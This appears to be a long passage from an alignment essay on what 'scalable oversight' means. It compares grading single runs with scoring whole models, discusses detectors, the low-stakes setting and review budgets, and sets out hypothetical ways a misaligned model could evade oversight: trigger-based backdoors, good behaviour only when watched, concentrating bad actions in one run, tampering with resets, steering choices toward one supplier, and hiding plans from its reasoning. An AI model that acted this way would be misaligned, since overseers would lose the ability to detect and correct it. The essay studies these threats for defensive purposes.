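Even with a fixed zero point and perfect information, the company would have to decide what "quality" means. Suppose it has measured two models exactly. Model A sometimes submits a fix that doesn't work, which wastes a little of a reviewer's time. Model B almost never makes a mistake, but once in a million tasks it opens a security hole that ruins a customer.

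| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks it fails | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Cost of each failure | 1 | 10,000 |
| Average cost per task | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Cost in the worst case | 1 | 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 trials | almost 100% | about 1% |

Model B is twice as good as model A on average but 10,000 times worse in the worst case. Neither is good in the strict sense of behaving well on every input, so pairwise discrimination would never require choosing between them. A metric has to rank them, and the ranking depends on how much weight the metric gives to rare disasters.

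At five thousand changes a day, A would cost the company 100 a day, spread over about a hundred small failures. B would cost an average of 50 a day, but as a single loss of 10,000 about every 200 days. A company that could absorb that loss might reasonably choose B. If the customer's ruin would also ruin the company, B's lower average matters little, because the company wouldn't survive to benefit from it.

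The average is also very sensitive to guesses about rare events. If the loss from a security hole is really 20,000, the two models are equal, and if it is larger, A is better even on average. The same happens if B fails twice in a million tasks instead of once. People rarely know either the loss or the failure rate to within a factor of two.

Testing will usually make B look even better than it is. In 10,000 trials, A will fail about 200 times, so its estimated average cost will be close to the true 0.02. B has only about a 1% chance of failing at all (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000), so 99% of the time the company will estimate its average cost as zero. In the remaining 1%, the company will almost always see one failure and estimate the cost as 10,000 divided by 10,000, or 1, a hundred times too high. No test of this size could give an estimate near the true 0.01.

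To have a 95% chance of seeing B fail at least once, the company would need about three million trials, or 600 days of the AI's normal work. This assumes that the trials are a random sample of real tasks. If B opens the hole only when it expects nobody to check, trials that look like tests may never reveal the failure. If A and B differed only on inputs outside the test set, any metric based on their test outputs would give them the same score, as with the two classifiers that agreed on every ambiguous example.

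Scoring models only by their worst case doesn't work well either. A model that ruins a customer once in a trillion tasks would get the same score as one that does it every day. Almost any complicated system probably has some input on which it does something terrible, so most models would get the same lowest score.

A more practical metric is the chance of a disaster over some period. At 5,000 changes a day, B has about an 84% chance of ruining at least one customer within a year, while A has no chance of doing so. To keep this chance below 1%, the company would need a model that fails less than once in about 180 million tasks. Establishing that with 95% confidence from random testing alone would require more than 500 million trials without a disaster, which would take about 300 years at the AI's normal pace.

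For this reason, people who care about the worst case usually search for failures deliberately or study the model's internals rather than rely on random trials. Either approach could reveal that a model is dangerous, but both are less useful for scoring it, because finding one failure after a long search shows that the failure exists but not how often it would happen in normal use.

### Choosing a model and training one

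A metric that works well for comparing models, the commenter's first use, may be useless for training them, the second use.

The simplest kind of metric is a detector that either flags a model as bad or lets it pass. Suppose a company has 1,000 finished models, half of them good, and the detector flags 90% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. Then 450 good models and 50 bad ones pass, so a model that passes is good with probability 450/500, or 0.90.

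Now suppose the company had used the detector during training, penalising each model whenever the detector flagged it. Training adjusts a model in whatever way reduces the penalty, so the model could become good, or it could stay bad and lose whatever the detector was picking up. If enough models stay bad in this way that the detector now catches only 30% of the bad models, 350 of them pass. If there are still 500 good models and 450 of them pass, a model that passes is good with probability 450/800, or 0.56, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 from picking one of the 1,000 at random.

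MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argued for using detectors only for selection. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that wants what its developers want, but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to a misaligned model that fails would make it pass.

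If the developer trains a model with a random idea, tests it at the end, and starts again with another idea whenever the model fails, the model that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule, because 9% of attempts produce an aligned model that passes and another 9% produce a misaligned model that passes. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, MacDermott guessed that the chance stays at about 10%, because the models that would have failed learn to pass without becoming aligned. He admitted that this guess was based on intuition, not mathematics.

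He compared it to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". Alice asks strangers in the street, and the first one to get it right probably does speak French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize on it, so the first person to walk past can look up the translation. Bob's test is worthless, even though it's the same as Alice's, because people can prepare for it.

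MacDermott concluded that training against a misalignment detector is doomed but that selecting with one is a good idea. He recognised that real developers try ideas similar to those that scored well last time, which gradually turns selection into a slow kind of training. He thought this was still much closer to random search than to ordinary training, and pointed out that in machine learning, overfitting to the data used for selection is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data.

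A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, objected that this can't be a general rule. The odds that a model is good once it has passed are

odds(good | passes) = odds(good) × P(passes | good) / P(passes | bad)

MacDermott's argument is about the last fraction, which shrinks when developers train against the detector. But training can also change the first term, the share of models that are good to begin with. In the example with 1,000 models, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the fraction is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives odds of 9 to 1. After training, the fraction falls to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. To get back to 9 to 1, the share of good models would have to rise from 50% to 87.5%.

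That is a lot to expect of a detector that models have learned to fool. MacDermott's critic thought it could happen if the training came early, before a model could deceive anyone and before its values had settled. Early pressure to look good might then make the model good, as people hope happens with children. This is possible but as speculative as MacDermott's guess, and it is a reason to train against a detector early rather than at the end.

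The critic also pointed out the cost. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of attempts pass, so the developer would train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. If each costs billions of dollars, the company may give up and release a model that failed. The critic suggested using a good detector on cheap throwaway models to learn which training methods tend to produce good models. Redwood Research suggested something similar in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, adding that iterating against a detector, or even training against it, is more useful the more robust the detector is.

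A more serious problem for selection is that the attempts may not be independent. One of MacDermott's readers expected that either alignment is easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If the developer keeps trying ideas until a model passes the test, one eventually will in either case, so the model that passes is aligned with probability 10%, the same as if there had been no test.

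The developer could still learn something by counting failures. If the first model passes, it is aligned with probability 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the second is aligned with probability 10%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the probability is about 1%. So a company that discards several models before one passes should trust that model much less than if the first had passed. MacDermott agreed that selection helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy.

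According to FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, experiments have given mixed results on whether detectors keep working when developers train against them.

All these calculations also assume that the detector's error rates are known. *Calibrating alignment evals* gives the example of an evaluation with a 97% pass rate, which means something very different if the evaluation catches 60% of bad models than if it catches 99%. Suppose 97 of every 100 models pass and the evaluation never flags a good one. About one in 3,200 of the models that passed is bad if the evaluation catches 99% of bad models, and about one in 50 if it catches 60%. To measure how many it catches, the company would have to run it on models it already knows are bad, and those might be easier to catch than the ones it is worried about.

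## Judging what a model did in one run

Trajectory-level oversight avoids most of these difficulties because the overseer grades one finished run, not the model. The problem is to get her grade g(i) as close as possible to r(i), the grade that run i deserves.

The correct grade for a run depends only on what the model did in that run. If a sound model and a sabotaged one take the same steps on the same bug report and submit the same fix, both runs deserve the same grade. The sabotaged model may do something terrible on the next report, but that doesn't change the grade for this one.

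Under this definition, the overseer can use any evidence to judge the run. She can run more tests, ask another AI to look for security holes, or study the model's internals for hints about which lines to check. This is still trajectory-level oversight as long as the result is a grade for that run.

### From grades to a score for the model

A company can turn these grades into a model-quality metric by averaging them. If D is the mix of runs it samples from, the average estimates

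Q_D(M) = the expected value of r over runs of M drawn from D

If the grades are right, the estimate improves with more runs, but it is only a score for M on D. Suppose 5% of the AI's changes are to payment systems, which the reviewers aren't allowed to see, and the rest earn an average of 9 out of 10. The average over all changes could then be anywhere from 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.6 to 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 10 = 9.05. Every change to the payment code could deserve a 1 even though this range is narrow, so the range is reassuring only to someone who cares about the average.

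Reviewers can check some kinds of run more often than others without biasing the metric. If they check one in two cryptographic changes and one in a hundred others, the company can count each cryptographic grade twice and every other grade a hundred times. But if they never check some kind of run, they have no grades for it, and weighting can't correct for that.

### Wrong grades and missing runs

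A reviewer who approves a bad model may have misjudged a run she saw. For example, she may have given a score of 8 to a change that lets an attacker guess a program's secret keys from the time of day.

A reviewer may also judge every run she sees correctly but never see a bad one. Suppose another model puts back doors only in code for one customer, who accounts for one in 50,000 runs. If reviewers grade 1,000 random runs, the chance that any of those runs involves this customer is only about 2%.

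An infallible reviewer would catch the guessable keys, but she would give the other model the same 1,000 grades as before. To do better, someone has to look for the unusual runs. In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) described tools from Transluce, where she works. Its investigator agents help people find bad runs by learning what kinds of situation trigger failures, and Docent helps people grade runs by turning vague descriptions of behaviour into concrete rubrics. The talk's title puts both finding and grading under scalable oversight, but only grading would count by the commenter's definition.

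The two problems also respond differently to training. If the reviewer overrates guessable keys, training will make the model produce more of them. But if the model handles a new kind of bug report badly, an accurate reviewer who sees the result can give it a low grade, and retraining will tend to correct the behaviour. The delay is serious only if the model can do a lot of harm before it is retrained.

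### When no single decision matters much

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which the delay wouldn't be serious. He called a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and only its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain matters to them. This excludes situations in which an AI can quickly seize control of resources or corrupt its own training.

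His formal version has an AI that receives inputs x[1], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], …, y[T]. It uses three quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility, meaning how well things go overall, if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned model would at every later step.
- ρ is a limit on how much one output can matter, so that U[t](y) − U[t](y′) is never more than ρ.
- k is the latency. The developer has time to train on everything up to step t before the AI makes decision t + k.

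The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve. The bound is useful only when ρk, roughly the damage the AI can do before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

It may seem odd to assume that the AI is aligned after step t. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a researcher's notes on Christiano's work, raises this point and suggests that it would be more natural to count the harm each action causes. But his assumption makes the losses add up exactly. Let y*[t] be the aligned model's output at step t. Once the AI has produced y[t], the best continuation begins with the aligned output at the next step, so

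U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])

When someone adds up the gaps U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) over all the steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) = the sum of all the gaps

The left side is the difference between what an aligned model would have achieved from the start and what the AI achieved. Suppose an aligned model would achieve 100, and the AI makes three decisions that lower the expected total by 2, 0 and 1. The total falls to 98, stays there, and then falls to 97, so the difference is 3.

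The developer therefore only has to keep the sum of the gaps small. Christiano first assumes that the objective is perfect, so the developer can calculate U[t](y). After each decision, the developer uses stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to adjust the model slightly towards outputs with a higher U. If the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the lowest point), a known theorem limits the total shortfall relative to a fixed aligned model to O(ρk√T).

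Suppose the company counts each day's changes as one decision and retrains every night, so that k = 1. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 10ρ over 100 days and 100ρ over 10,000 days. The bound on the average daily loss therefore falls from 10% to 1% of the largest loss that one day's changes could cause.

Under this arrangement, the company doesn't have to anticipate difficult inputs. If it takes on customers who use an unfamiliar programming language, the AI may write bad code at first, but the reviewers grade that code and the AI adapts.

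The mathematics doesn't strictly cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex, but Christiano expected something similar to hold. He argued that failing to find the best network in training hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. He added that anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find. He granted that nobody can calculate U exactly, since it may depend on facts that people won't learn for years. A realistic aim would be to do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time.

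An imperfect objective makes more difference. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a version of the bound for a system that still makes mistakes in a share ε′ of cases after training has worked as intended:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The new term grows in proportion to T, so its average doesn't shrink over a longer period. With ε′ at 1%, the company in the example could lose 100ρ to adaptation over 10,000 days and another 100ρ to these remaining mistakes. After that, it could lose more to the mistakes than to adaptation. So in the low-stakes setting, the overseer's accuracy eventually limits how well the model does.

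### Objections to the low-stakes setting

Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of making a model pursue it robustly. One commenter thought other assumptions would separate them about as cleanly, such as assuming that the AI is trying to optimise the true reward. Christiano replied that this assumption is unclear when there are several reasonable ways to extend the reward to new kinds of input. The commenter then proposed a reward for every possible state of the world, but Christiano asked what form those states would take. He was also wary of assuming that the AI finds the best possible policy, because this ignores how much data it would need.

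They eventually agreed that low stakes is the better assumption because it describes the AI's situation rather than the AI itself, so it is harder to assume the difficulty away. Christiano admitted that a researcher could still cheat a little, since U depends on how the developer trains the model.

Another commenter objected that much of the generalisation problem remains. The model can adapt to new inputs gradually, but the training signal must generalise to them at once. In the example of the unfamiliar programming language, the AI can learn slowly only if the reviewers can judge that code from the start. This seems right, and it means that the low-stakes setting depends mostly on trajectory-level oversight. The same commenter worried that assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano had said elsewhere in the discussion that a method must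 deal with any high stakes it introduces, because the assumption covers only the original situation.

A reader also questioned the comparison with the best aligned model the developer could train. The company's real alternative might be to keep its human programmers, who might do better than any such model, and the bound doesn't cover that case.

A low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand those steps, things can still go badly wrong, just more slowly.

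One later commenter thought existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, are much less confident. They want to train an AI through debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, but they don't think anyone can yet use this method to make a strong argument that an AI is safe. One reason is that nobody knows how to keep the AI from avoiding certain winning strategies during training so that the developer can't reinforce them.

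They do show how a developer might argue that a particular use is low-stakes. Their example is an AI that does research for its developer. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. To make the argument, the developer would compare the number of bad actions the AI is likely to take in one run with Z, the smallest number that could cause unacceptable harm.

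Suppose the AI takes 2,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and Z is 10. It will take two bad actions per run on average, and if they occur independently, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. But a model with bad intentions could concentrate its bad actions in one run. If all 2,000 actions were bad in one run out of a thousand, and none were bad in the others, its error rate would still be 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues would also grade the AI's actions and retrain it during each run, which should make this harder, but only if the overseer recognises the actions as bad.

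### What remains when the stakes are high

Christiano divided the whole alignment problem roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and the commenter on Marks's post cited this split to support his narrow definition. The second part concerns harm that a model could do in a few decisions, before anyone has time to retrain it. If an AI escapes from its datacentre in three steps, a low grade for the run comes too late to prevent the escape. Rare failures, new kinds of input, and models that behave well only during training matter again here.

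The notes on Christiano's work describe this part as a problem about many episodes, each producing a transcript and a reward. The developer has a catastrophe detector that is reliable but takes a lot of resources to run, perhaps a person working with a trusted AI and plenty of time. The AI fails if a catastrophe ever happens in the real world, but a catastrophe on made-up inputs during training is fine. The aim is an AI that earns about as much reward as the best AI that never causes a catastrophe.

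This detector is a trajectory-level overseer because it judges one transcript at a time. Even with the detector, the developer has to find the inputs that lead to catastrophe.

Even in chess, an AI could face far too many states for the developer to run it on all of them before each episode and train away every catastrophe. A more practical approach is *adversarial training*, in which a second AI earns points for finding inputs that make the first behave catastrophically. But a model could wait to behave catastrophically until it sees something that nobody can fake, such as a blockchain that will reach a certain length only in 2030. In a relaxed version, the second AI also earns points for describing such an input without producing it.

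High-stakes problems are easier in one way, because they exclude gradual harm from many small decisions. Oversight can also still help if it comes early enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the AI generate many candidate actions and judging them before it takes any. They doubt that this would be enough by itself, and it would greatly increase the number of actions to judge.

### The cost of judging every action

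Shlegeris argues that people overseeing an AI will more often lack the time to understand its actions than the ability. The AI will take a great many actions, and people would eventually understand any one of them, but they can't spend long enough on each. He accepts that an AI could become so advanced that no human could understand what it does, which is how people often explain scalable oversight, but he thinks this case is less central.

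He expects much of the risk to come from the first AIs capable of transforming the world, which may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that people would miss a dangerous action by one of these AIs if they spent the project's whole budget on checking that one action. But the project has to spread its budget over all the AI's actions, and he finds it very plausible that some dangerous ones would be too subtle to catch with their share of it.

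Suppose an AI takes 100,000 actions a day and a company pays for 200 hours of review each day. That is 7.2 seconds per action. If the reviewers check a random 1% instead, they have 12 minutes for each of the 1,000 actions.

Suppose that 100 of the day's actions contain a flaw that takes ten minutes to find. If the reviewers spend 7.2 seconds on each action, they will find none of these flaws. If they instead check a random 1% of actions properly, they will find one flaw a day on average, and none on more than a third of days. But if an inexpensive automatic filter picks out the 1,000 most suspicious actions, and these include 60 of the 100 flawed ones, the reviewers will find 60 in the same 200 hours without getting any better at judging code.

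Shlegeris sees improvements like this, which make oversight more accurate for the same money, as the main point of scalable oversight. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies one such method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). SOLiD uses a lie detector to route suspicious responses while people label training data.

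If the reviewers grade only the actions that the filter marks as suspicious, the average grade will make the model look worse than it is, so the company should still check some actions at random. The 40 flaws that the filter missed may also be of the same kind every day, in which case the reviewers would hardly ever see a flaw of that kind.

The company also has to choose between training on a few careful grades and many hasty ones, and the better choice depends on how much the model learns from each. Shlegeris suggested that if larger models learn more from each grade, it may be best to buy far fewer grades and pay much more for each. A commenter pointed him to a paper that found this pattern in reinforcement learning, though with several agents acting together. Shlegeris also thinks researchers should plan for a future in which they can produce a few grades themselves, but only slowly and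 at great expense. He compares this to finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Each one takes researchers so long to find that they can't quickly recheck a model after every change.

Christiano separates throughput from latency. Throughput is too low when the company can't afford enough grades of the quality it needs, and latency is too high when the grades arrive too late. Suppose three specialists need a month to judge one cryptographic change. Hiring ten more teams would let the company judge more changes, but each would still take a month, during which the AI would take another three million actions. The AI may sit idle if it has to wait for approval, but if it doesn't wait, the developer retrains it on old information, which means a larger k in Christiano's formula.

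Sampling also adds a delay. If a bad action happens ten times a day and reviewers check a random 1% of actions, they will take about ten days on average to see one, and by then it will have happened about 100 times. Retraining every night doesn't help until someone has graded an example.

More money won't always solve the problem. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that judging one would cost more than the whole project, in which case it wouldn't matter in practice whether people could judge it with unlimited time. Debate has a related weakness, because an AI may make an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Giving the human judge another hour would probably not help much if two very capable AIs can't find the flaw.

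### What it means to understand an action

A commenter on Shlegeris's post wasn't sure what it would mean to understand a single action. The commenter asked how anyone could understand a maze-solving AI's left turn without understanding its whole plan for the maze.

The answer was an example similar to the bug-fixing AI. To rate a change and decide whether it is actively harmful, a reviewer would need to understand its purpose, the relevant parts of the codebase and the tests the AI added.

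The commenter then restated the claim as people understanding each subproblem and its solution. The reply was that people only need to understand a subproblem well enough to tell how good the AI's answer is, not well enough to know the best answer. A reviewer who doesn't know how to write a fast sorting routine may still be able to test whether one works.

Another participant thought people do have to break the work into steps with specific aims, perhaps with an AI suggesting the steps. In a maze, they could judge only where the AI ended up and how long it took, since nobody cares about each turn and harmful side effects are very unlikely unless the AI is extremely intelligent.

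Someone else suggested that people understand an action better when they have a more accurate model of the states that could have led to it. This goes beyond trajectory-level oversight. Two AIs might turn left in a maze for different reasons. Knowing those reasons would help predict what each does in the next maze, but the turn was equally good either way.

### Harmless actions that add up

The definition is harder to apply when the harm comes from a combination of runs. Suppose the bug-fixing AI adds customers' names to an error log that only staff can read. In another run, it gives outside contractors access to the error logs, which would be reasonable if the logs contained nothing private. A reviewer who sees only one of these runs has no reason to object, but the contractors can now read the customers' names.

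The notes on Christiano's work contain a more extreme version, in which a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful in itself. The notes leave open whether to treat each precondition as a harm, which would make the case low-stakes, or to call the whole thing a high-stakes failure.

The case seems to be high-stakes under Christiano's definition. U[t] is calculated as if the AI will be aligned from the next step on, and an aligned AI wouldn't add the last precondition. The first 99 preconditions therefore barely reduce U[t], and the hundredth destroys all the remaining value. Since one decision can do that much damage, ρ is huge.

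It also follows that the hundredth action deserves a terrible grade. A reviewer who knew about the other 99 could give it one, or even block it if she saw it beforehand, so the remedy is to show her more of the history. But finding the relevant history takes a long time. With 100,000 runs a day, there are about five billion pairs, and someone who spent one second on each would need 158 years.

Sometimes no single action deserves a bad grade, even with the full history. *Unexploitable search* points out that a task such as coding often has many correct solutions, and that a misaligned AI could exploit the choice among them over time. Suppose the bug-fixing AI often has several equally good fixes and always picks the one that uses software from a particular supplier. Every fix deserves a 9, but after a year the company can't operate without that supplier. The paper proposes a zero-sum game,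 in which one player's gain is the other's loss, designed so that an AI playing it as well as possible would not exploit these choices.

Buhl and colleagues recognise the same danger in their research example. Their calculation works only if each run is isolated, since otherwise bad actions could accumulate across runs. Resetting the datacentre helps, but an AI might interfere with the reset, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they are based on the same system.

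The supplier case shows a gap in the commenter's definition, because a reviewer could grade each run correctly and still miss the harm. The obvious fix is to let her grade a set of runs together. She would still judge only what the model has done, not what it might do on other inputs, so this change keeps most of what the commenter wanted.

### A good run with a bad plan in it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be part of the record. Suppose the AI submits a clean fix, but in its reasoning it plans to write good code here because people audit this project, and to put a back door in a different project next week. The actions deserve a 9, but nobody should keep using the model.

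Under Christiano's definition, writing down the plan does no harm in itself, because the AI would never carry it out if it were aligned from the next step on. But if the AI left the plan where another AI could find it and act on it, writing it would be a harmful action that the reviewer should mark down.

Planning a crime is arguably bad behaviour even if nothing comes of it, but a reviewer who counts plans has to judge intentions, which are often unclear. The AI may have considered the plan and rejected it, or described it only as an example of what an attacker might do. *Misalignment classifiers* discusses language models that look for intentionally misaligned behaviour in transcripts, and argues that "intentionally misaligned trajectory" is too fuzzy a concept to survive testing by a red team, a group trying to fool the classifier. Control monitors, which review transcripts to inform decisions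 such as whether to block an action, are easier to test with a red team. A monitor deciding only whether to allow the clean fix could reasonably let it through, even though a classifier should flag the run.

The reviewer should give the actions a 9 and report the plan separately, as evidence about the model. Lowering the grade because of the plan might teach the model to leave such plans out of its reasoning without giving them up, and the reviewer would lose her only warning.

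## The arguments for a narrow and a wide definition

A reviewer who gives the clean fix a 9 and separately reports the plan for a back door is grading the run and warning about the model. Presumably everyone in the 2024 exchange would want her to do both, but they disagreed about whether the warning also counts as scalable oversight.

The commenter argued for the narrow meaning in a few sentences, and Marks defended his looser use almost as briefly, so readers have to supply some of the premises.

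### Is judging a run a separate problem?

The commenter thought it was good to have a word for assessing a model's actions on particular trajectories, and probably good to separate the difficulties of that assessment from others. Separating them makes sense only if a company can solve one without solving the other.

The company can judge runs well and models badly. A reviewer who never makes a mistake about a run will still approve a model that puts back doors only in the code of a customer she hasn't looked at. It is less obvious that the company could judge models well and runs badly. If it somehow knew that its bug-fixing AI was good in the strict sense of behaving well on every input, it would also know that every run was good. That would include the run that produced the unreadable cryptographic change, because the bug report behind the change was one of the inputs.

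A reviewer who knows that a model is bad still knows almost nothing about a given run. A bad model is one that goes wrong somewhere, and the fix on the reviewer's screen may still deserve its score of 9. An average score doesn't help much either. If the AI's changes deserve 8.7 on average, the reviewer knows roughly what to expect, but not whether this change has a flaw. Hardly any real model is good in the strict sense, so companies will nearly always need someone who can judge the run.

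Google DeepMind divides its own work along similar lines. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) separate the task of telling whether an AI's answers are good from that of working out which problems to train it on. The company's researchers also distinguish two faults. In *specification gaming*, a model exploits a flaw in the feedback it gets, and better judgement of its answers should help. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those it trained on, even if the feedback was fine. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list the company's work on strengthening overseers and its evaluations of whole models under separate headings.

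Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method listed under the oversight heading, doesn't fit the commenter's definition because it doesn't improve the overseer's judgment. The model learns to seek approval for each step separately, and the overseer bases her approval on where she expects the step to lead. This removes the incentive to cheat over several steps, even if she couldn't detect the cheating. MONA therefore deals with much the same danger as methods that do fit the definition. Shah and Farquhar describe it as an alternative to their usual aim of amplifying the overseer.

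The separation is harder to maintain when the overseer is an AI. Before a company relies on an AI reviewer, it has to know how the reviewer will grade changes that nobody else checks, which is a question about a model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, write that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally. They warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system, and call for research on verifying it.

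Checking a sample of the AI reviewer's grades would reduce the problem. A reviewer that tried to protect the bug-fixing AI would have to do so almost every time to keep it from being caught. If the AI leaves the same back door in ten changes and the reviewer independently lets each one through with probability one half, the chance that all ten get through is less than one in a thousand. Google DeepMind's researchers make a similar point and suggest testing AI reviewers on artificial failures that look like real ones. So the commenter's problem is separate enough to study, but anyone who solves it with an AI reviewer will also face a smaller version of the problem he excluded.

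### Would a perfect metric be enough?

The commenter also thought that scalable oversight in the wide sense would suffice to solve the whole safety problem. He meant this as an objection. His argument seems to have three premises:

- In the wide sense, solving scalable oversight means having a metric that scores every model correctly.
- Anyone with such a metric can get a safe model.
- The name of one problem in AI safety shouldn't cover all the others.

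Even if the commenter guessed Marks's meaning correctly, it's far from clear that a metric is enough to get a safe model, because using a metric to recognise a good model doesn't produce one.

Suppose a company has a perfect metric and a training method that produces a good model with probability p. If attempts are independent, the company will need an average of 1/p attempts to get a good model. If p is one in ten, that means ten attempts, and the company can use the metric to decide when to stop. If p is one in a million, it means a million attempts, which no company could afford. If p is zero, the company will use the metric to correctly reject every model it makes.

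The company could also train on the metric, as the commenter hoped. Models can learn to fool an imperfect detector but not a perfect metric, because only good models score highly on it. Training could still fail, for example if the metric gives good models a 1 and all others a 0. Such a metric is ideal for choosing between finished models, but early in training every small adjustment leaves the score at 0, so the developer can't tell which adjustments helped.

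Schwettmann describes a similar difficulty at Transluce, whose investigator agents search for situations that trigger bad behaviour. When the behaviour is very rare, an agent almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Transluce therefore sampled from a second model and used the results to calculate a lower bound on how likely the behaviour is, which gives a smoother reward. A metric for training models would likewise have to distinguish bad models from slightly less bad ones.

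The metric would also have to be fast. If scoring a model takes an hour and training involves 100,000 adjustments, scoring the model after each one would take more than eleven years. A metric also can only score a model that already exists. If the model can escape while the company trains or tests it, even a correct score may come too late to prevent it.

A perfect metric guarantees that a careful company never releases a bad model by mistake. That is a large part of safety, but not all of it. Dragan and colleagues list misuse, accidents and structural risks alongside misalignment. For example, if a thief steals a good model and retrains it to attack power stations, the altered model would score low on the metric, but the thief would have no reason to act on the score.

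So the premise is false as stated, though the commenter could defend a weaker version. In the wide sense, scalable oversight would still include rare failures, new kinds of input and deceptive models, which all have their own names.

A bigger problem for his argument is that it also applies to the narrow meaning. Suppose an overseer could judge every proposed action correctly, instantly and for free. The company could then block each bad action before the model took it, and wouldn't need to know whether the model was good. If the model tried to insert a back door next month, the overseer would catch it then. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly hold that people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs, and always endorsed those outputs correctly.

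The commenter might reply that his definition covers only how well the overseer judges a run, not whether she can judge every run in time. But then he should allow the same restriction on the wide meaning, and ask only for a metric that scores models correctly, however slowly. Perfect oversight of either kind would solve a great deal, so sufficiency is a poor reason to prefer one meaning. It also has little bearing on imperfect oversight, which is all anyone is likely to have.

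### The low-stakes split

The commenter also complained that the wide usage "doesn't play nicely" with the division of alignment into low-stakes and high-stakes problems. A metric for whole models would have to account for the rare inputs that lead to catastrophe, so the wide meaning covers both kinds of problem.

But trajectory-level oversight is useful in both low-stakes and high-stakes settings, since a catastrophe detector judges one run at a time. The difference is that accurate grades are most of what the developer lacks when stakes are low, but when stakes are high the developer also has to find the dangerous inputs in advance.

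This still gives some reason to want a word for judging runs. Suppose the company starts holding every change for a day before it reaches customers, and can cancel it during that time. The model is the same, but its mistakes now do less harm, and the company can get more of the safety it needs from good reviewing. It is useful to be able to say that the company now depends more on scalable oversight and less on knowing what the model would do elsewhere. But someone who doesn't find this split helpful has no reason to choose a definition that fits it.

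### Marks's reasons for a wider use

Marks wrote that he spends most of his time thinking about the sycophantic reward hacker, which produces some outputs that are bad in ways that are hard to notice. He described two ways his work could help people notice these flaws.

One approach is to build detectors for particular kinds of bad output. Suppose a company has two classifiers meant to detect tampering with measurements, and they agree on every case that people can check. Researchers might find out which one really responds to tampering by looking inside them. The company could then run that classifier on the AI's outputs.

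The other is to show people where to look. Researchers might notice that a model is processing information about one camera in a possibly suspicious way. They would then consider clever ways of tampering with that camera and, after a lot of targeted checking, might find the hack.

Both examples end with a judgement about a particular run, so they already count as scalable oversight by the commenter's definition and don't support changing it. A definition can be wide in the evidence an overseer may use or in what she judges. Marks's examples are about the evidence, which the commenter's definition never limited to the model's outputs.

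Marks also found that people were often surprised when he said he wanted to apply interpretability to scalable oversight. He thought many of them divided alignment into two fields that don't interact, one called scalable oversight and one about deceptive models, and put interpretability in the second. He wrote that these people tend not to realise that ELK is centrally a scalable oversight agenda.

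He seems right about ELK, even by the narrow definition. If a reviewer could ask the bug-fixing AI whether its cryptographic change opens a security hole, and get an answer based on what it knows, she could grade the change. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formalizes this connection. It considers giving a person a translation of a model's internal concepts, so that her beliefs about what happened in a run match the model's. Her feedback is then no longer ambiguous, since nobody has to guess what she misunderstood. The paper compares this to ELK, in which a person can question a "reporter" about anything the AI knows.

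Some researchers would still hesitate over the label. One said that methods that rely on a model's internals and need little human supervision could be called scalable oversight, but weren't what they would most centrally mean by the term.

ELK's place in the field doesn't affect whether a verdict on a whole model should count. That question matters most for schemers, because a schemer may behave perfectly in every run that anyone checks. Marks admitted that he had confused the discussion by bringing up scheming, which he didn't see as the central problem he was trying to solve.

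His remaining reason, that "evaluating models" already suggests tests for dangerous capabilities, does concern whole models. The confusion would matter because such tests measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it would try to do. A model may be able to break into a bank's computers but never try, or it may try and fail.

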